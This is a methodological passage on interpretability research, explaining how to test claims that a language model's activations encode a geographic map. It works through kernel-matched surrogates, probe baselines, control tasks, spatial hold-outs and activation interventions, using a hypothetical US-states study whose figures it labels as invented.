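The matched-kernel test is unavoidably circular, because we estimate the kernel from the data we want to explain. On a ring where similarity depends only on separation, averaging the similarities at each distance gives back the original matrix exactly. The surrogates then have the same expected components as the data, whatever made neighbours similar. A kernel fitted to almost any smooth layout will reproduce it approximately, so passing the test means only that the decline of similarity with distance is enough to produce the plot. The model could still use a circle of months that passes the test.

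The test is better at detecting departures from a single kernel, such as clusters, extra components or places where similarity fades unusually fast. It should reject a single smooth kernel for the two parties in Congress, since members on either side of the gap differ far more than their left–right positions would predict. It might also reject one for historical years in Wikipedia, where the curve has kinks at the two world wars. For the months, the interval between them left 13 per cent of the variation in Storan and colleagues' co-occurrences unexplained. Surrogates could show whether this is more than a sample of that size would produce by chance.

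Whether a pattern counts as a departure depends on which kernels we allow. If we allow only kernels that fall steadily with distance, the odd–even split in the nuclear physics network is a clear departure. But if we build the kernel by averaging the similarities at each distance, it will be higher at separations of two and four than at one and three, and the surrogates will have the same split. Researchers therefore need to choose the type of kernel before they see the result, and explain why they would expect that type if the effect were absent.

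Rejecting the null model doesn't identify a cause either. If the similarity between populations faded faster from east to west than from north to south, the data would reject a kernel that treats all directions alike. But similarity can depend on direction because of unequal migration, as in one simulation by Novembre and Stephens, or because of an expansion, as in those by François and colleagues, and we could fit a new kernel in both cases. McVean's two pairs of villages are a harder case, because no test based on expected similarities can distinguish histories that lead to the same expected similarities.

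An independent estimate of the kernel removes the circularity. Karkada and colleagues estimated theirs from word counts, without using the language model's activations, so the predicted layout of months and years could have failed to match the activations.

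## How would one test a reported map from start to finish?

Suppose a research team reports that a language model contains a map of the United States. The team gave a 32-layer model the names of the 48 contiguous states, recorded the activation at the last token of each name and ran PCA. At layer 20, a plot of two components looks like the country, with Maine and California in opposite corners. Linear probes predict the latitude and longitude of states left out of training with an R² of 0.85. The team, its model and its scores are invented, but the facts about the states and the results from named studies are real.

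The team should first say what it means by "contains a map". It could mean that the states are arranged roughly as on a map, that the model worked out this layout instead of learning which words appear together, or that the model uses the layout to answer questions.

### Choices made before looking

Next, the team fixes the items, prompts, layer and components before it sees any results. Some state names are ambiguous, since Georgia is also a country and Washington is also a city. A prompt such as "She grew up in the state of Georgia" removes the ambiguity without using the word "location", which might itself bring out geographic structure.

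If the team searched for the map, it should count the plots it searched. The first ten components can be paired in 45 ways, which makes 1,440 plots over 32 layers. If each plot from a model without a map had a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking this good, and the plots were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 76 per cent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but it's hard to say by how much. The team can avoid this problem by running the same search on every artificial dataset and comparing the best real plot with the best plot from each.

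*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper recreates this mistake in a copy of BERT that has random weights and no training. It tests every combination of layer and component, and several correlate "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. According to the paper, these correlations would probably not remain significant after a correction for the number of tests.

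The team could also choose its layer using other places, such as Canadian provinces, and then test it on the US states only once. Barenholtz normally chose layers using a separate part of the training data. When he left out whole continents, he fixed the layer in advance because his usual training data included places from every continent.

### Vector length and token position

A leading component can reflect a token's position in the text. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, often including the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these massive activations put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance on PC1 in the middle layers of ten models. The table shows PC1's share of the variance for four of these models when certain tokens are left out. Special tokens are markers such as the one that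 opens a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

One extreme item is enough to cause this. If 47 activations typically lie at distance 1 from their centre and a 48th lies at distance 20, PC1 holds about 89 per cent of the variance and mostly separates that one item from the rest.

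Suppose the team gave the model each name on its own, with no opening marker. If "Texas" is a single token, it would be the first token in the text, but the last token of "New Mexico" would not be. PC1 would then separate short names from long ones. Seven of the ten two-word names belong to states east of the Mississippi, so PC1 would also correlate slightly with longitude.

The remedy is to put every name in the middle of the same sentence, then compare the PC scores with the norm (length) of each activation vector. The map passes this check if, for example, PC1's correlation with the norm falls from 0.97 to 0.1 and the two geographic gradients move up to PC1 and PC2. If the map disappears, the original plot reflected token position.

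For Qwen-2.5-7B, leaving out the first token is not enough, but filtering activations by norm may work better. In a related model, Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan dropped activations with norms more than five times the median. This removed only 0.8 per cent of activations, but PC1's share of the variance at layer 7 fell from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. Deleting PC1 is riskier here, because once the prompts are fixed it may be the east–west gradient.

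### Comparison with smooth noise

The team now uses the Procrustes score to measure how well its plot matches the real map, and compares that score with those of surrogates that have the same covariance kernel. Suppose the score is 0.86. None of 999 shuffles of the state names does as well, but 412 of the 999 surrogates do, which gives a p-value of 0.41.

The shuffles support the modest claim that the states are arranged roughly as on a map. The surrogates show that similarity fading with distance is enough to produce a match this good. If only three surrogates had scored at least as high (p = 0.004), the layout would be more faithful than a smooth kernel would produce, and the team would have to explain the extra accuracy. A score below nearly all the surrogates would suggest that something other than location, such as spelling or politics, takes up part of the leading components.

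### What is there before the layers do anything

The probes need baselines too. The team trains the same kind of probe on several simpler representations of the same names:

| Representation | What it can draw on | Invented R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Tokens that names share | 0.08 |
| Static word embeddings | Word associations | 0.61 |
| The model's own token embeddings, averaged | Associations learned in training, without context | 0.58 |
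| Trained token embeddings, random layers | The same, mixed at random | 0.55 |
| Trained model, layer 20 | Everything the model has computed | 0.85 |

With these numbers, word associations would account for much of the score, and the team would need to explain only the gain from 0.61 to 0.85. If the static embeddings had also reached 0.85, the probe's score would not be evidence of anything beyond word associations.

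An untrained network can score above zero because it gives the same token the same random vector every time. Some neighbouring states share a word in their names, such as North and South Dakota, North and South Carolina, and Virginia and West Virginia. Random layers scramble the vectors but preserve some of their similarity. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports this effect in untrained versions of three language models. A search for interpretable features in the untrained models found nothing coherent, but their average scores were still 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models.

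Beating chance can therefore be very easy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained BERT with those on 100 randomly initialised copies. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every trained layer beat chance by a wide margin, but none did statistically distinguishably better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The paper also repeats one of Gurnee and Tegmark's place-name tests on Pythia-160m, a very small model. The trained layers did only slightly better than random layers that received the trained token embeddings.

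If a probe does equally well on trained and random layers, it gives no evidence that the trained layers added any information. They may still contain the information, since much of it may already be in the token embeddings. The comparison can be run with as few as 20 random networks, for which the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

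They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its slightly higher accuracy is poor evidence that it found more grammar in ELMo. The linear probe was also slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, possibly because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

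A high score on a control task reflects the representation as well as the probe, because any representation that identifies words makes random labels easier to learn. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74 per cent on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

For the states, the original control task is too easy to pass. Each name appears only once, so a probe trained on random coordinates cannot predict the coordinates of a left-out state. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard and colleagues shuffled place coordinates ten times and reported how much lower the error was with the real ones. Comparing against shuffled coordinates can reveal a faulty analysis, but with enough data any smooth arrangement will pass.

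A stricter control replaces latitude with an artificial variable that changes just as smoothly across the country. If the probe predicts several such variables with an average R² of 0.80, smoothness alone is enough to explain most of its R² of 0.85 for latitude.

The team can also design controls for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a written chain of reasoning will help a model reach the answer. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could succeed using position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. For a map, the team could give all places in a region the same random location and, separately, shuffle the real coordinates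 within each region. A good score on the random regional locations would mean that the probe can identify regions, whether or not the model has arranged them correctly.

### Why random splits flatter a probe

When the team leaves out Vermont, New Hampshire is usually still in the training set. Ecologists have had the same problem with forest maps. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to calculate the mass of trees per hectare in about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They trained a machine-learning model to predict this mass from satellite images, climate and terrain.

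| How they chose the test squares | R² |
|---|---|
| A random tenth at a time | 0.53 |
| One of 44 geographic clusters at a time | 0.14 |
| Single squares, no training data within 50 km | about 0.15 |
| Single squares, no training data within 100 km | about 0 |

Tree mass was autocorrelated over distances of up to about 120 kilometres, so a randomly chosen test square had many similar squares in the training set. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the one given satellite and environmental data. Ploton and colleagues then predicted the coordinates from those data, with a typical error of 25 kilometres. The original model could therefore infer a square's rough location and predict a value close to those of its neighbours, without learning much about what makes forests dense.

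The remedy is a blocked hold-out, which leaves whole regions out of the training data. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux and colleagues argued that this overcorrects, because it forces a model to extrapolate, which is harder than filling gaps between nearby measurements. In simulations by Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, reported in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026), random splits overestimated accuracy when the measurements were clustered, and blocked splits underestimated it when the measurements were spread evenly. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend test points that are about as far from the training data as the places where people will use the predictions.

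That advice is for people who need an accurate map, whereas the team wants to explain a language model's activations. Linnenbrink and colleagues say that studies aimed at explanation probably call for tests that force extrapolation, so the blocked hold-out is a reasonable choice here, as long as the team knows how to interpret a failure.

Leaving out Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska makes a hole surrounded by other states, while leaving out the six New England states removes a corner of the map. Suppose the median error is 250 kilometres when single states are left out, 380 for the hole and 900 for New England. The team should run the smooth surrogates through the same splits. If their error for New England is also about 900 kilometres, the model's failure is what we would expect from fading similarity, and it doesn't rule out a curved map. If the model's error were 300 kilometres and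 the surrogates' were 900, the model would have some structure beyond smoothness, perhaps a direction for longitude that continues past the training states.

It's better to report these errors in kilometres than as an R² for each region, because a blocked test set may contain less variation (*Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, 2023). For example, a probe with a root-mean-square error of two degrees of latitude has an R² of about 0.8 across all 48 states, but the same error gives an R² of about −1.2 within New England, because those states differ so little in latitude.

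### Order within regions, and what is left over

The US Census Bureau groups the states into nine divisions, such as New England and Mountain. A state's division alone accounts for about 97 per cent of the variance in longitude, but only about 57 per cent in latitude. A probe could therefore predict longitude almost perfectly without any information about whether Nevada is west of Utah.

To test this, the team measures the correlation within divisions, as Barenholtz did within countries. Suppose the correlation for latitude is 0.5 for the model, 0.3 for static embeddings and 0.45 for typical surrogates. The model would then order states within divisions better than static embeddings do, but about as well as we would expect from smooth similarity. A correlation near zero would suggest that the probe mostly recognises divisions.

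Researchers who remove one kind of information from the activations to see what it contributed need to compare the effect with that of removing the same amount of anything else. Barenholtz made this comparison when he removed what static embeddings could predict. Removing random directions with the same total variance lowered the correlations within countries by at most 0.01, so the larger drop he found came from what he removed rather than the amount.

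The team can also remove the smooth waves and run PCA on what remains. Karkada and colleagues give formulas for the waves when items are evenly spaced. The states aren't evenly spaced, so the team fits a kernel and computes its eigenvectors at the states' real positions to get the waves. It then subtracts, say, the first five from every coordinate of the activations before running PCA, and does the same for the surrogates.

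If the remainder looks like the surrogates' remainder, a smooth kernel describes the layout well. Otherwise, the team looks at which states stand out. The first remaining component might separate two-word names from the rest, which would reflect spelling. Another might separate the former Confederate states from their neighbours, including Virginia from West Virginia. Distance alone would not explain such a sharp historical boundary, although the model could have learned it from word associations. This step can't show that the waves were meaningless, because a model that had inferred geography would have them too.

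### Changing the activations

Only an intervention can test whether the model uses the map. The team needs questions whose answers depend on location, such as whether Colorado or Nebraska is farther north (Nebraska is, by about two and a half degrees). The team then shifts Colorado's activation along the probe's latitude direction by the equivalent of four degrees north. If the model uses this direction as latitude, it should now place Colorado north of Nebraska but still south of Montana.

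The team repeats this with other pairs of states and with random shifts of the same size, some of them within the space in which the states' activations differ. It also asks the model for each state's capital. If the model now gives Colorado's capital as Cheyenne, the shift has made it treat Colorado as Wyoming, and the new answer about latitude could come from a remembered fact about Wyoming.

| Shift | Latitude answers that change as predicted | Capitals that change |
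|---|---|---|
| Along the latitude direction | 60% | 3% |
| Random, anywhere | 4% | 1% |
| Random, where the states differ | 15% | 12% |

These invented results would be good evidence that the model uses the direction at this layer for this kind of question. If random shifts within the differences between states had changed as many latitude answers as predicted, the effect would have been general disruption.

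If the latitude shift had no effect but other shifts of the same size did, the map might still matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that networks often have several routes to the same answer, and one can compensate when researchers disturb another.

### Checks for each claim

| Claim | Checks it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The states are arranged roughly as on a map | Choices fixed or counted, norm and token position, shuffled names | The map disappears when no name comes first in the text |
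| The layout reflects more than word associations and smooth similarity | The checks above, plus matched surrogates, static and untrained baselines, smooth control tasks, left-out regions, order within regions and the remainder | Baselines and surrogates do as well on every test |
| The model uses the layout | The checks for the first claim, plus interventions with random shifts of equal size and unrelated questions | Random shifts change the answers as often, or the capitals change too |
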